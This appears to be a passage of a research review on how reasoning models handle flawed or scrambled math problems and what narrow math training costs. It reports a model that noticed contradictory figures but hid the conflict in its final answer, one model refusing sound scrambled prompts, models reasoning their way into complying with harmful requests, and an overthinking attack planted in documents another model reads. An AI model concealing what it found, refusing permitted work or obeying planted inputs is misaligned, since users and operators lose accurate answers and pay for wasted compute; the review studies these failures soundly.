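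Fan and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from RL that rewards correct answers without limiting length enough, and that it spreads through distillation. To test the distillation idea, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 responses that DeepSeek-R1 had written to the undefined formulas. The model then wrote longer responses to grade-school problems, particularly flawed ones, and abstained less. However, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 6 percent of those formulas, so nearly all the training examples probably showed a model failing to abstain. The experiment therefore shows that a few examples can teach the failure directly, but not whether ordinary distillation on sound problems teaches it too.

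### Noticing the flaw without acting on it

To find out whether the models had noticed the missing facts, Fan and colleagues split each chain of thought into steps and had GPT-4o look for any step that doubted whether the problem could be solved. On the grade-school problems, nearly every chain contained one:

| Model | Chains that express doubt | Average step of first doubt | Responses that abstain |
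|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 16.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.3% | 3.9 | 24.6% |
| S1.1-32B | 100% | 1.6 | 16.0% |

Reasoning models also tend to double-check sound problems, but the team doesn't report the same count for those. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 54 steps per flawed problem, so the judge had many chances to find something that resembled doubt. But if false alarms were rare at any one step, the first would usually come much later than step two, so most of these early doubts are probably real.

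*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model noticed a contradiction but didn't tell the user. The problem gives two figures for how much yarn Mariah uses: a quarter of a 364-yard skein, which is 91 yards, and 182 yards. Her grandmother uses half a skein, and the question is how much they use together. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its chain of thought that the two figures contradict each other, considered a misprint or a bad translation, and decided to ignore the quarter. Its final answer was 364 yards and didn't mention the conflict, so someone who read only that answer would not know that the model had chosen between two figures. Ignoring the 182 yards instead would have given 273.

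The yarn problem comes from the team's Premise Critique Benchmark, which has 1,200 flawed problems. Some contain contradictions, and others include a partial solution with a mistake. Li and colleagues ran each problem once without a warning and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors.

| Model | Class | Reports flaw, no warning | Reports flaw when told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
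| DeepSeek-V3 | General-purpose | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 38.2% | 77.9% |

The table shows that o4-mini can find most of the flaws when told to look. Li and colleagues suggest that models like it detect the flaws internally but leave them out of their answers. The table doesn't establish this, because o4-mini may not have noticed many of the flaws without the instruction. The team also didn't try the instruction on sound problems, so it is unknown how often o4-mini would report flaws that aren't there.

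The instruction made DeepSeek-R1's responses to flawed problems much shorter. On the easier problems, the model averaged 956 tokens for sound versions, 2,590 for flawed ones and 1,014 for flawed ones with the instruction. A flaw alone therefore doesn't make the model write at length. Much of the extra text may go into working out whether the user wants an answer or an objection, which the instruction makes clear.

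### Running to the token limit

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* measures how often reasoning models fail to finish. It tests five small models on unanswerable problems, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per response, and sorts the responses into three types. In a correct abstention, the model says that it can't answer. In a "hallucinated answer", it invents the missing information, which is a form of blind solving. In "cognitive fixation", it is still reasoning when the tokens run out.

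One problem is to evaluate an expression containing ⊗, an undefined operation. A fixated model kept returning to the same phrase in the problem. At one point it wrote that there might not be enough information, then continued with the question of whether the operation was associative.

The table gives the share of each type on 284 flawed problems, many based on competition mathematics. The last column comes from 300 simpler word problems.

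| Model | Correct abstention | Hallucinated answer | Cognitive fixation | Fixation, simpler problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 16.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 16.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% | 0.3% |

The larger model in each Qwen family got stuck less often, and on the simpler problems only the two smallest distilled models got stuck regularly. All five models could have answered "I don't know" instead, because the prompt allowed it.

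DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from a math-specialised base and R1-Distill-Llama-8B from a general one, yet their fixation rates are almost the same. A model evidently doesn't need specialised mathematical pretraining to get stuck this way.

These rates don't show how much of the fixation the flaws caused, because the team doesn't report a comparable rate for sound problems. The models solved only 61 to 70 percent of the sound problems in the harder set, and some of those failures may also have run out of tokens. The token limit was fairly low, so a few fixated responses might have finished under a higher one.

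The published averages also don't quite fit the rates. If 55.3 percent of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's responses had used all 10,000 tokens, its average length would be at least 5,530 tokens, but the reported average is 5,088. Either some of these responses stopped early without an answer, or the average excludes some of them.

The researchers tested whether the fixated models had recognised the flaw by interrupting them wherever they wrote "wait" and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model could correctly abstain. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were right. This second test is easier than it looks, since the request reveals that there is a flaw.

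Better evidence comes from the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it writes. The team trained a simple classifier on these activations, using 2,000 pairs of sound and flawed problems. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier could tell the two apart with more than 80 percent accuracy for most models, where guessing would give 50 percent. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, perhaps partly because it was detecting doubts the model had already written down.

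The title's claim that the models "err knowingly" is a little too strong. When interrupted, models that went on to fail answered "I don't know" less often, and with lower confidence, than models that went on to abstain. They had some indication of the flaw, but a weaker one than when they abstained.

### Do reasoning models catch more flaws or fewer?

Reasoning models did best on the UMP benchmark. Ma and colleagues report absolute scores on flawed problems of 0.891 for Grok-3-Reasoning and 0.815 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.607 for GPT-4o, the best general-purpose model. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.635, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 0.267. These last two models share the same mathematical pretraining, so it can't have destroyed the ability to flag flaws.

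Different scoring may explain much of the conflict with Fan and colleagues' results. A model can earn full marks on UMP by naming a flaw, proposing a correction and then solving the corrected problem, but Fan and colleagues count only responses that decline to answer or ask for the missing fact. The flaws also differ, since only about 12 percent of UMP's problems lack a needed fact.

The judge for UMP may also have read the chains of thought. If so, it could have given credit for noticing a flaw that the final answer never mentions, as in the yarn problem. Ma and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models, saying the scores would be unfair because OpenAI hides the models' reasoning.

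Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with or without a long chain of thought. Li and colleagues tried both settings, without any warning about flaws:

| Model | Reports flaw, no long reasoning | Reports flaw, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 24.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.7% | 35.3% |

All three models reported more flaws when they reasoned at length. The improvement took many more tokens, with Qwen3-235B's average response to the easier flawed problems growing from 347 to 3,629. In contrast, DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, reported only half as many flaws as DeepSeek-V3. Whether a long chain of thought helps a model report flaws seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

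Even a model that catches most flaws can get stuck on an easy one. In one UMP problem, someone cuts a cake into four pieces, then one friend eats three and another eats two. Grok-3-Reasoning, which has the highest score of all 19 models, wrote more than 5,600 tokens about it, though the arithmetic uses only single digits. Ma and colleagues also report that the model ran for over 800 seconds on some questions without giving a final answer. They don't say how many, and server delays could account for part of the wait.

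DeepSeek-R1's response to the apple-picking problem shows a milder form of overthinking. The response includes a question about whether anyone can pick half an apple and divides 15 by 2 several times before giving the answer 22.5.

### Sound problems that have the same effect

Models can also produce long, useless output on problems that aren't flawed. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word or writing the text around the edge of a rectangle. In nearly every case they told the models how to undo the change. The mathematics stayed the same, and a person with pen and paper could recover the original text.

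On the rectangle version, Nemotron-7B, an open reasoning model from Nvidia, generated an average of 27,000 tokens, out of a limit of about 32,000, and solved none of the problems. When the text ran up and down the columns of a grid, Qwen3-30B averaged 13,000 tokens with 1 percent accuracy. The team used a temperature of 0.7, so greedy decoding does not explain these results. Unscrambled AIME problems can also take thousands of tokens, so scrambling accounts for only part of the length.

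Scrambled and flawed problems may cause trouble for a similar reason. In both cases, the model can't find a solution that passes its own checks, and it keeps trying instead of reporting the difficulty.

A long failed attempt may also make it harder for a model to recover. Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated, unscrambled problems in one prompt and found that open models became less accurate on the last one as the number of earlier problems grew. While the models worked on the last problem, 10 to 16.5 percent of attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier ones. Thousands of tokens of fruitless rechecking could interfere in the same way, though the experiment didn't include flawed problems.

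*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues) tests models for needless reasoning, using 150 prompts that people find easy to understand and answer but that many prominent models don't handle well.

### Exhausting a service with short questions

Every token a model generates uses the operator's computing time. If a one-line question can trigger thousands of tokens, an attacker can send many such questions to slow a service down or run up its costs, even if the model answers them correctly.

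*Inducing Overthink* (2026) tested this on four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. Hand-made questions with missing premises produced responses 3.2 times as long as normal, consistent with Fan and colleagues' results. An automated search for questions that produce even longer responses raised the figure to 26.1 times. For scale, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on Fan and colleagues' sound grade-school problems, and 26 times that is about 32,000 tokens.

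A limit on response length caps the cost of each question. But hard problems without flaws can also need tens of thousands of tokens, so a limit strict enough to stop the attack would cut off some legitimate work. Quotas and per-token charges discourage attackers from sending the questions themselves, but give less protection when an attacker plants a question in a web page or document that someone else's model will read, because that person then pays.

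Screening for flawed problems would only partly help, since models can also get stuck on sound problems whose text is scrambled. Operators could also monitor the reasoning and stop it when it seems not to be making progress, provided the monitor can tell a hopeless problem from a hard one.

### Do the models of 2026 still get stuck?

The best reasoning models probably get stuck much less often. In Golikov and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 lost only 3 percent of its accuracy on average when the text was scrambled, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, mostly because it refused to work on the scrambled prompts. Refusing a sound problem is also a failure, but it uses much less compute than writing 27,000 tokens.

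The BrokenArXiv results provide more direct evidence on flawed problems. None of GPT-6 Astra's responses was a stall, but the results don't show how much the model wrote before reaching its conclusions, so it may still overthink.

Nearly all measurements of stalling and overthinking on flawed problems come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Many of these are small open models that anyone can still download and run, and they will keep behaving this way.

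## What does a model lose when it is trained narrowly on mathematics?

Narrow training on mathematics can make a model worse at following instructions, calling software tools and answering everyday questions. How much worse it gets depends on the training method, the quality of the solutions and the length of training. Some abilities that seem lost return after a little more training.

None of the studies in this section tested flawed problems. They make it more plausible that specialisation could weaken a model's tendency to object, but they don't show that it caused the low scores of math-specialised models on UMP.

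### How training on one subject changes another

A language model uses the same parameters for every subject. Training on math adjusts them to make the example solutions more probable, which also affects how the model writes an email or answers a trivia question. If the training set contains only math, nothing in it corrects unwanted changes to how the model handles other tasks.

A toy model with two parameters shows the effect. It describes each request with two numbers. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 if the request involves calculation and 0 otherwise. A math problem is therefore $x = (1, 1)$ and a request for an email is $x' = (1, 0)$. The model multiplies each number by a parameter and adds the results to get a score $s$ for how strongly it favours long, step-by-step reasoning. A training step on the math problem changes the email's score by

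$$\Delta s(x') = \frac{x \cdot x'}{x \cdot x}\,\Delta s(x)$$

If the step raises the math problem's score by 1, it raises each parameter by 0.5, and the email's score also rises by 0.5. The model is now more likely to use long reasoning in emails, although it never trained on one. Real networks are far more complicated, but a small update for one input similarly changes the model's output on other inputs that depend on the same parameters.

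### Erased, or no longer triggered?

A model that stops doing something may have lost the ability, or may still have it but no longer use it when asked. An ordinary test score looks the same in both cases. Researchers can tell the two apart by briefly retraining the model on part of the old material and testing it on the rest. If the ability is gone, the retraining should help little with material it didn't cover.

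*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes such a test on a model that learned one task and then another. Retraining on half of the old task's data brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100 percent when done within the first 150 steps of the new task, and to 96 percent when done at the end, which shows that the model had kept almost everything it seemed to have forgotten.

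Both kinds of loss can happen together. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose recall of old facts collapses and then recovers while they train only on new ones. Individual facts then erode slowly, and only this second loss lasts.

The clearest case in mathematics is Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers trained the general-purpose Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million formal math examples, then used reinforcement learning on Lean problems. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting model could still call software functions. Qwen3-32B scored 89.4 percent, while Goedel-Prover-V2 scored less than 5 percent, even when the prompt told it to use tools.

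Chung and colleagues then fine-tuned the specialised model on 100 examples of searching a library of Lean theorems, repeating the set 128 times. Its score on the general function-calling test rose to 83.8 percent. The examples contained no general-purpose functions and used a different call format, so the training probably revived an old ability more than it taught a new one. The remaining gap of about six points could be a real loss or an incomplete recovery.

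The ability to question problems might survive specialisation in the same way. The large effect of hints on the math-specialised models in FaultyMath is consistent with this, but nobody has measured how readily those models objected to flawed problems before their mathematical training.

In a second study of Lean provers, *Construction-Verification*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) attribute a broader loss of instruction following to specialisation. They wrote 200 problems in applied mathematics, many of which require a model to define a solution explicitly and then prove it correct. They report that specialised provers often skipped the definition or tried to fill it in with proof commands.

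The scores are weak evidence. With 16 attempts per problem, the two specialised provers solved 8 problems each, while the three general-purpose models solved 9, 12 and 12. A gap of one to four problems could easily be due to chance. The team also didn't measure instruction following separately or compare the provers with the models they were built from. The function-calling result is more convincing because it includes that comparison.

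### The same problems, learned in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran the most detailed comparison of SFT and RL for training on mathematics alone. They used each method to train Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions, on the same 47,000 problems.

For SFT, the team used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to write the solutions and kept those with correct final answers. One version of the training set included Qwen3-32B's long reasoning and another did not. For RL, the team used GRPO, as in Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-R1, and rewarded correct answers.

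The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Test | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, average of four tests | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| CoQA: questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval: following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
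| HaluEval: spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Non-reasoning, average of the four above | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The averages here are calculated from the individual scores. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for the RL model on other reasoning, but the model's scores on the four tests (science, coding, planning and medical exams) average 51.0. With the recalculated average, the RL model still leads, but by about 6 points instead of 15.

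SFT with long reasoning improved math almost as much as RL did, but it more than halved the average score on non-reasoning tasks. RL raised that average, largely because of CoQA. The RL model gained less than a point on instruction following, so RL is better described as preserving this ability than improving it.

Some of the SFT model's scores are too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. It scored 2.3 percent on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell factual content from invented content, and random guessing should do far better. The model probably often failed to give its answer in the format the scoring software required. That is still a failure for the user, but the model seems more likely to have stopped using the ability than to have lost it.

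The decoding settings may also have exaggerated the damage. Huan and colleagues used greedy decoding for CoQA, IFEval and HaluEval, and models trained on long reasoning from a teacher are especially prone to loops under greedy decoding. Of the four math tests, the team ran only OlympiadBench greedily, and it was the only one on which this SFT model got worse, falling from 27.9 to 25.0 percent. On AIME 2024, at a temperature of 0.6, the model improved from 13 to 52 percent. Greedy decoding can't explain everything, because the model also did very well on a planning test run with greedy decoding.

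### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a Transferability Index, which compares a model's gain outside mathematics with its gain in mathematics. They first work out the average relative change over a group of $n$ tests:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{a_i}{b_i} - 1\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the trained model's score on test $i$ and $b_i$ is the base model's. The index for non-reasoning tests compares the average change on those tests with the average change on the math tests:

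$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{non}}}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

After supervised fine-tuning with long reasoning, the model's scores fell by 83.0 percent on CoQA, 43.6 percent on MC-TACO, 38.9 percent on IFEval and 93.6 percent on HaluEval, an average fall of 64.8 percent. Its math scores rose by an average of 157.0 percent. Dividing the average change on the first four tests by the average change on the math tests, then multiplying by 100, gives an index of −41.2. The model trained with reinforcement learning has an index of +29.3.

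The sign of the index is informative, but its size can mislead. The SFT model trained on short solutions has an index of −250.2, about six times as negative as that of the model at −41.2, even though it kept more of its non-reasoning ability. The formula divides a model's losses by its improvement in math, and this model's math scores barely improved.

Relative changes also give too much weight to tests on which the base model scored very low. An increase from 10.0 to 28.2 percent on CoQA counts as a gain of 182 percent. Without CoQA, the RL model's index would fall from 29.3 to about 5.

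The index for other reasoning has the same problem. Its planning score rose from 10.7 percent to more than 65 percent for every trained model. Recalculating the index from the printed scores gives about 86 for SFT with long reasoning and 84 for RL, instead of the published 68.6 and 79.6. By the recalculated figures, the two methods transferred about equally well to other reasoning tasks.

The team also calculated the index for 15 other models. On non-reasoning tests, it was negative for all nine models trained by SFT and positive for five of the six trained by RL. However, seven of the SFT models started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so those seven had more to lose than the RL models, which all started from base models. The gap remained between two models, both called General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B, that shared a base model and a source of training problems that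 extended beyond mathematics. The index was −56.6 for the SFT version and +38.9 for the RL version.

Developers sometimes accept a loss elsewhere in return for better math. In *Scaling Reasoning without Attention*, Zhao, Wu and Kong (2025) built general and math-specialised versions of one model. The math version scored higher than the general one on AIME 2024 (42.9 percent against 35.2) but lower on a coding test (71.3 percent against 81.7).

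### How far the models moved

Huan and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. As a network processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. The team reduced these lists to two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, and measured how far the average position of the lists moved during training.

| Training | Shift on math | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning | Non-reasoning score |
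|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| SFT, short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0% |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |

How far a model moves during training evidently doesn't predict how much it forgets. The team thinks the RL model kept its abilities because it moved least, but on non-reasoning text it moved almost as far as the SFT model with long reasoning, which scored 32 points lower. The SFT model trained on short solutions moved three times as far as the one with long reasoning and still scored higher.

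Changes in the output probabilities fit the scores better. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a model gives token $v$ probability $p(v)$ after training and $q(v)$ before, the divergence is

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

A trained model's divergence from the base model is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. On IFEval prompts, which are unrelated to mathematics, the divergence was 0.283 for the SFT model trained on short solutions and 0.019 for the RL model. On math problems, the figures were 0.372 and 0.084.

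One IFEval-style prompt asks for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting, with a title in double angular brackets. The team compared how each trained model and the base model ranked the tokens in the trained model's response. For the RL model, only 14 tokens changed rank, mostly ones suited to the task, such as "formally" and the brackets. For an SFT model, 158 changed, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". Longer responses contain more tokens that can change, so the counts exaggerate the contrast, but the SFT model still brought a habit from math solutions to writing an email.

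### Longer training can reverse the loss

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, dispute the idea that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics inevitably damages other abilities. They trained the same base model on 20,480 math problems with long solutions, which Qwen3-32B had written and a program had checked for correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar pattern of better math and worse instruction following. After eight passes, most of the scores that had fallen were higher than the base model's.

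The quality and form of the solutions mattered too:

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500 | Coding | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Checked solutions with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

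Training on the NuminaMath solutions, which Ren and colleagues treat as low in quality, lowered the model's math score. A model can therefore lose general abilities without getting better at math.

Responses became much longer early in training, then shortened as performance recovered. At the early checkpoints, models often kept exploring the same kinds of unproductive path. A developer who stops training at that point may release a model that overthinks, although Ren and colleagues didn't test whether it would overthink flawed problems.

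Huan and colleagues trained for only one and a half passes, so they may have measured the SFT model near its worst. The two teams' results are hard to compare directly because Ren and colleagues tested instruction following at a temperature of 0.6 rather than with greedy decoding. InternLM2.5-20B, from a different developer, did not fully recover. It started at 51.1 percent on instruction following and was still at 46.9 percent after eight passes. Very aggressive training eventually made Qwen3-14B worse again, even at math.

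### Why RL may forget less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence. Many models with different output probabilities can solve the same task. Reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original because it trains on responses the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards responses it would rarely have written.

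Suppose a base model gives wrong responses a total probability of 60 percent, correct response A 30 percent and correct response B 10 percent. RL could remove the wrong responses and keep the ratio of A to B, leaving A at 75 percent and B at 25 percent. If a teacher always writes B, SFT would push B towards 100 percent. Both models would then always be right, but the KL divergence from the base model would be about 0.92 after RL and 2.30 after SFT. The larger change from SFT does not improve accuracy and may disturb other behaviour.

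*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that SFT forgets more than RL across several tasks and models, and emphasises the benefit of training on a model's own responses. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a related explanation. Even when every example is correct, SFT also fits the examples' writing style, which can change predictions that were previously correct. Its proof covers only a very simple model that outputs a single token.

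If the source of the responses is what matters, SFT and RL differ partly because SFT trains a model on another model's writing, while RL trains it on its own. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) supports this reading, noting that SFT on text from a different model can damage abilities.

Other researchers doubt that RL has a built-in advantage. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT with suitable data can generalise as well as RL or better. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that poor results from SFT may reflect unfavourable training conditions. It also describes a case in which SFT followed by RL looked worse than rival methods because of software bugs, but performed best after researchers fixed them.

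These findings are about how well a model handles new tasks, whereas *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* are about how well it keeps old abilities, so both sides could be right. SFT may teach skills that transfer widely and still, under many common settings, weaken more of the model's earlier abilities than RL does.

The debate also leaves out the further pretraining that Qwen2.5-Math went through before SFT and RL. That stage could have changed the model more than the other two, and comparisons of SFT with RL don't measure its effect.

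### Brittleness inside mathematics

Specialised models can also fail on sound math problems that differ slightly from familiar ones. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen2.5 models on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of rewritten grade-school problems from GSM8K. The rewrites first change the names and numbers, then add one or two clauses that require more steps. In one problem, the added clauses change a price after 25 minutes and offer a conditional discount.

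| Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (general-purpose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GSM8K | 95.3% | 81.8% | 65.1% |
| New names and numbers | 90.0% | 75.8% | 54.8% |
| One clause added | 76.8% | 61.6% | 32.0% |
| Two clauses added | 68.0% | 47.0% | 5.0% |
| Two clauses, after eight worked examples | 42% | 26% | 0% |

The 7-billion-parameter math model gets about a third of the hardest questions wrong, but almost none of the originals. Much of the drop in accuracy may come from the added difficulty, since each clause adds work. Changing only the names and numbers lowers its accuracy by just about five points.

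The effect of the worked examples is more surprising, because examples are meant to help. They came from the easier original questions, so the model may have imitated solutions with too few steps, but the reason isn't established. Chen and colleagues used 100 questions for the versions with two clauses, and a fall from 68 to 42 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

Specialisation doesn't seem to cause this brittleness. At 1.5 billion parameters, the general-purpose model lost 60 points between the original questions and those with two added clauses, while the math model lost 35. The comparison includes no general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. The results show that a model can score high on GSM8K and still have trouble with edited problems.

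### Effects on safety behaviour

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the training data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely reduced safety. Filtering out dangerous material can't prevent this, because the training data contains none.

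Ren and colleagues found the same kind of damage from training on mathematics. Their models became better at reasoning but worse at refusing harmful requests, and this loss was much larger when the training solutions included long reasoning. The trained models' reasoning sometimes included justifications for complying, such as that a request was "for educational purposes". The training that restored instruction following therefore didn't protect safety.

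*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* describes cases in which later, harmless SFT erased a trained behaviour but left the model's general abilities intact. A developer who checks only ordinary benchmark scores would miss such a change.

### Finding mistakes and checking conditions

Two studies test skills close to those a model needs for flawed problems. In one of them, *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested SFT and RL models on five separate skills: calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding mistakes. The RL models performed fairly evenly across these skills. The SFT models were often strong in one skill, such as calculation or finding mistakes, but fell below the base model in others.

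Training on mathematics can thus leave a model good at finding mistakes. However, the mistakes in this test were in solutions to sound problems, and the model was prompted to look for them. A model could do well on this test and still never point out a flaw in a problem it was told to solve.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, studied a failure they call premise oversight, in which a model applies a theorem without checking its conditions. They asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applied to triangles with various angles. The theorem requires a right angle, but models leaned towards "yes" even for triangles without one, especially when the question contained the misleading words "right angle".

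The team found premise oversight in the original models as well as after ordinary SFT on math solutions, so SFT didn't create it. They argue that SFT often makes such errors worse because models learn to associate keywords with solution steps. In their tests, SFT lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 30.6 to 23.4 percent on MATH-500 and from 56.3 to 39.0 percent on a set of grade-school problems.

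## Why would training on mathematics make a model worse at questioning a problem?

Training on mathematics might weaken a model's common sense, teach it that objecting to a problem is not rewarded, or leave its ability to find flaws intact but unused. There is little evidence that it weakens common sense. There is better evidence that training on solvable problems makes models abstain less, and that many models can still find flaws when something prompts them to look.

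### Lost common sense

Ma and colleagues suggest that specialised training may make a model lose some of its general understanding. They base this on the test in which several math-specialised models did noticeably worse than other models at judging whether phrases such as "there are 2.5 people" make sense.

A low score could also reflect a tendency to say yes, because the test, as described, uses only unreasonable expressions. A model that accepted everything would score zero, and one that rejected everything would score 100 percent. Adding sensible phrases, such as "there are 3 people", would show whether the math-specialised models can't tell the difference or just tend to accept whatever they are given.

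The models may also have attempted the wrong task. A model trained mainly on worked solutions might treat "there are 2.5 people" as the start of a problem and begin calculating. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on mathematics alone can badly damage instruction following, which makes this plausible. Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to "yes" and "no" would avoid this problem.

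Even a fair test of absurd phrases would cover only part of the benchmark. Ma and colleagues rewrote problems whose flaws were this obvious, so the absurd number may appear only in the model's own working, as in the votes problem. A model that rejects 66.67 votes when asked about it directly may still get that number while solving a problem and continue without questioning it.

Knowing that people come in whole numbers also does little to help a model notice a missing price or two contradictory conditions. These two kinds of flaw make up about 40 percent of the benchmark. If lost common sense were the main cause, math-specialised models should fall furthest behind on absurd quantities and much less on contradictions. A breakdown of their scores by kind of flaw would show whether they do.

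### Objections earn nothing

Every problem in Qwen2.5-Math's reinforcement learning had a reference answer, so a response that objected to the problem always scored below a correct answer. The Qwen team had also kept only problems that models solved at least a quarter of the time. At that rate, all 32 responses to a problem would fail only about 1 time in 10,000, so an objection was nearly always compared with at least one correct answer.

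Penalising a model for objecting to sound problems is reasonable. But if training includes no flawed problems, the model can stop objecting altogether without losing any reward.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may have added to the effect, because the Qwen team chose the answers to many synthetic problems by a vote among attempts. If a problem was flawed and most attempts ignored the flaw, the model learned from a solution that ignored it too. How often this happened is unknown.

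### When abstaining would pay

Suppose a developer adds flawed problems to the training set. A response earns 1 point for correctly answering a sound problem or abstaining on a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. Let $P$ be the probability that a particular problem is flawed, given what the model has read and worked out, and let $q$ be the probability that the model answers correctly if the problem is sound. The expected rewards are

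$$\text{answering: } (1-P)\,q \qquad\qquad \text{abstaining: } P$$

Abstaining pays when $P > (1-P)\,q$, which rearranges to

$$P > \frac{q}{1+q}$$

| Chance of solving the problem if it is sound ($q$) | Abstaining pays when $P$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 |

If the training set has no flawed problems, the probability $P$ that a problem is flawed is always zero, so abstaining never earns a point. If it has some, a good solver should abstain once a flaw is about as likely as not. A poor solver should abstain at a much lower $P$, even on many sound problems, because it is unlikely to earn the point by answering.

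The share of flawed problems affects how seriously a model should take a warning sign. Suppose a fractional number of people appears in the working of 60 percent of flawed problems and 5 percent of sound ones. In a set of 1,000 problems, 100 of them flawed, the sign appears in 60 flawed and 45 sound problems. A problem with the sign then has a 57 percent chance of being flawed, so a model with $q = 0.9$ does better to abstain. If only 10 of the 1,000 problems are flawed, the chance falls to 11 percent, and the model does better to answer.

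*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests a related incentive on sound grade-school problems. The small general-purpose model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and lost $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the model's accuracy exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The model's initial accuracy was 70.1 percent, so always abstaining would outscore always answering once $\lambda$ exceeded about 2.3.

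With penalties below the threshold, the trained models abstained on 1 to 3 percent of new problems, compared with 2 percent before training. In another run, the break-even accuracy was 75 percent, slightly above the model's starting accuracy, but training raised the model past that point within 40 steps and it kept answering. The reward strongly influenced how often the model abstained, but at four times the threshold penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

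### Refusals before and after training

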